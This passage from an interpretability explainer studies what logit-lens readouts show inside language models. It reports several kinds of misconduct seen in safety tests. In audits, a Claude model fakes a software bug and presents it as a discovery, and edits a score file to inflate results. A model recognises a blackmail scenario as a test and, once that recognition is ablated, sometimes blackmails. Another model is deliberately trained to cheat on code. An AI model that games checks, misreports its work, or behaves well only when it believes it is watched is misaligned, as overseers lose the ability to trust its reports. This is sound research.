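A list of words also does not specify how the words relate, and a longer vocabulary would not fix this. Butlin and colleagues give the example of a dog that does something and a dog to which something happens. A model might represent these differently, but both could appear as "dog". This ambiguity matters in safety tests, where "fake" could refer to a document the model is reading or to one it is about to fabricate.

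### Unspoken words in alignment tests

Both meanings of "fake" occur in the safety tests. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant in a version of the blackmail scenario that Goel and colleagues used with Haiku 4.5. Before the model wrote anything, the readout included "leverage" and "scandal" at the emails about the executive's affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the announcement of the assistant's shutdown. It also included "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, which suggests that the model recognised the scenario as artificial.

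To test whether this recognition affected its behaviour, Gurnee and colleagues ablated the directions for 28 words and word fragments such as "fake", "fictional" and "benchmark" in the middle layers.

| | Unaltered model | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

The result is evidence that recognising a test contributes to the model's good behaviour, though in most runs the altered model still refused, on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. The altered model was compared with an unaltered one, not with one that had lost 28 unrelated directions, so general disruption could account for some of the difference. The ablation also didn't test the effect of "leverage". That word appeared in a model that never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, so its appearance may show only that the model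 had identified blackmail as possible.

In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, "fake" referred to the model's own conduct. After failing to find a bug in some software, the model decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the readout when the model changed its plan, and "fake" appeared at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. In another test, the model edited a score file to make a system's performance look better, and the readout included "manipulation" as the model typed the false values.

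The researchers also studied a model that others had deliberately trained to cheat on programming tasks. On ordinary coding requests, its readout at the start of a reply contained words such as "secretly", "trick" and "fraud", while an ordinary model's contained almost none. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, treats these words as evidence of a malicious goal. But many of them already appeared after the first stage of training, when the model had been trained on documents about cheating but not yet rewarded for cheating. The words may therefore partly reflect an association between programming and trickery learned from those documents.

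A training experiment is better evidence that such words can affect behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 on unfinished tasks, each followed by a question about the model's principles and an ethical reflection. They then gave it transcripts in which an agent had fabricated a software bug, and asked for a progress report without mentioning reflection. The training lowered the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means presenting the bug as real. Ablating 176 directions for words such as "honestly" and "ethical" raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25, so general damage from the ablation is unlikely to explain the rise. On a second test, which used role-play, similar ablation reversed only part of the improvement and made the original model worse.

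### A detection signal that weakens before the output

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, February 2026) found a different change near the output of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 64-layer model. The study tested whether the model can detect interference with its own activations. While the model processed the first part of a conversation, the researchers added a direction for a concept such as "death" or "programming" to layers 21 to 42. They then stopped adding it and asked the model whether someone had injected a thought.

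The model almost always answered "no". Injecting a concept raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also explained how a model could access its earlier activations, injecting a concept raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

The logit lens showed a difference between conversations with and without an injection, starting at about layer 48. The difference was largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100%. It fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected also peaked at layers 61 and 62 and then dropped. Two larger models showed a similar weakening in their final layers.

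Layers 58 to 62 of Qwen are 91% to 97% of the way through the network, close to where Claude's late region begins. But in Claude, the next token replaces a concept that was not the intended output, while in Qwen, the last layers lower the probability of "yes", which is already a possible next token.

A distinction can also survive a fall in probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" is 3 after an injection and −1 without one. The probabilities of "yes" are then 95% and 27%. If the last layers subtract 6 from both differences, the probabilities fall to 4.7% and 0.1%, but the differences are still 4 apart. A uniform push towards "no" might explain part of the result. It would not by itself explain the loss of information about which concept the researchers had injected, since the model answered that question with a number from a list, not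 with "yes" or "no".

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned during training to deny unusual abilities, but they did not test this. In a study of Gemma3-27B that they cite, Macar and colleagues ablated a direction associated with refusing requests, which raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. That fits the suggestion, although the same mechanism may not operate in Qwen. The signal may also be less specific than it seems. Injections hardly changed answers to clear factual questions, but they shifted answers to some confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points.

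### After a concept has shaped the answer

When a concept disappears from Claude's readout after influencing the next word, its effect survives in that word. In an experiment where Opus 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the top number in the readout was 21 at about layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only near the end. Gurnee and colleagues then replaced each number with another by adding the difference between their average activations, a form of patching that doesn't use the lens. Replacing the 21 changed the answer only at around layer 71. Replacing the 42 worked at around layer 79, and replacing the 49 worked only in the last few layers. Once the model has doubled the 21, later layers no longer need it, whether or not it is still there.

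A model can also use the same concept differently at different depths. In one test, a sentence mentioned croissants and the Louvre, and the model had to name either the country described or a different one. Ablating the "France" direction in layers 38 to 54 barely affected the model's ability to name France when asked for the country described, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different one. Ablating the direction in layers 75 to 92 made "France" less likely under both instructions. The model apparently uses the concept in the earlier layers to avoid saying "France" and in the later layers to say it.

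The readout can't show whether a concept remains in the last layers, because it ranks words against one another. If "orange" and "edly" are the only two words, and a middle layer gives them scores of 3 and 1, the probability of "orange" is 88%. If a later layer raises the score of "edly" to 10, the probability of "orange" drops below 0.1%, even though its own score is still 3. A probe trained on the last layers could test whether the concept remains. In the Alice and Bob models, such a probe could still read the truth at the last layer.

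Even if the last layers erased a concept at one token, the model could still use it at the next. Attention works layer by layer, so the middle layers at a later token can read what the middle layers held at an earlier one. The Qwen experiment depends on this route because the researchers stopped injecting the concept before they asked their question. Any trace of it could reach the answer only through what the model had stored for the earlier tokens.
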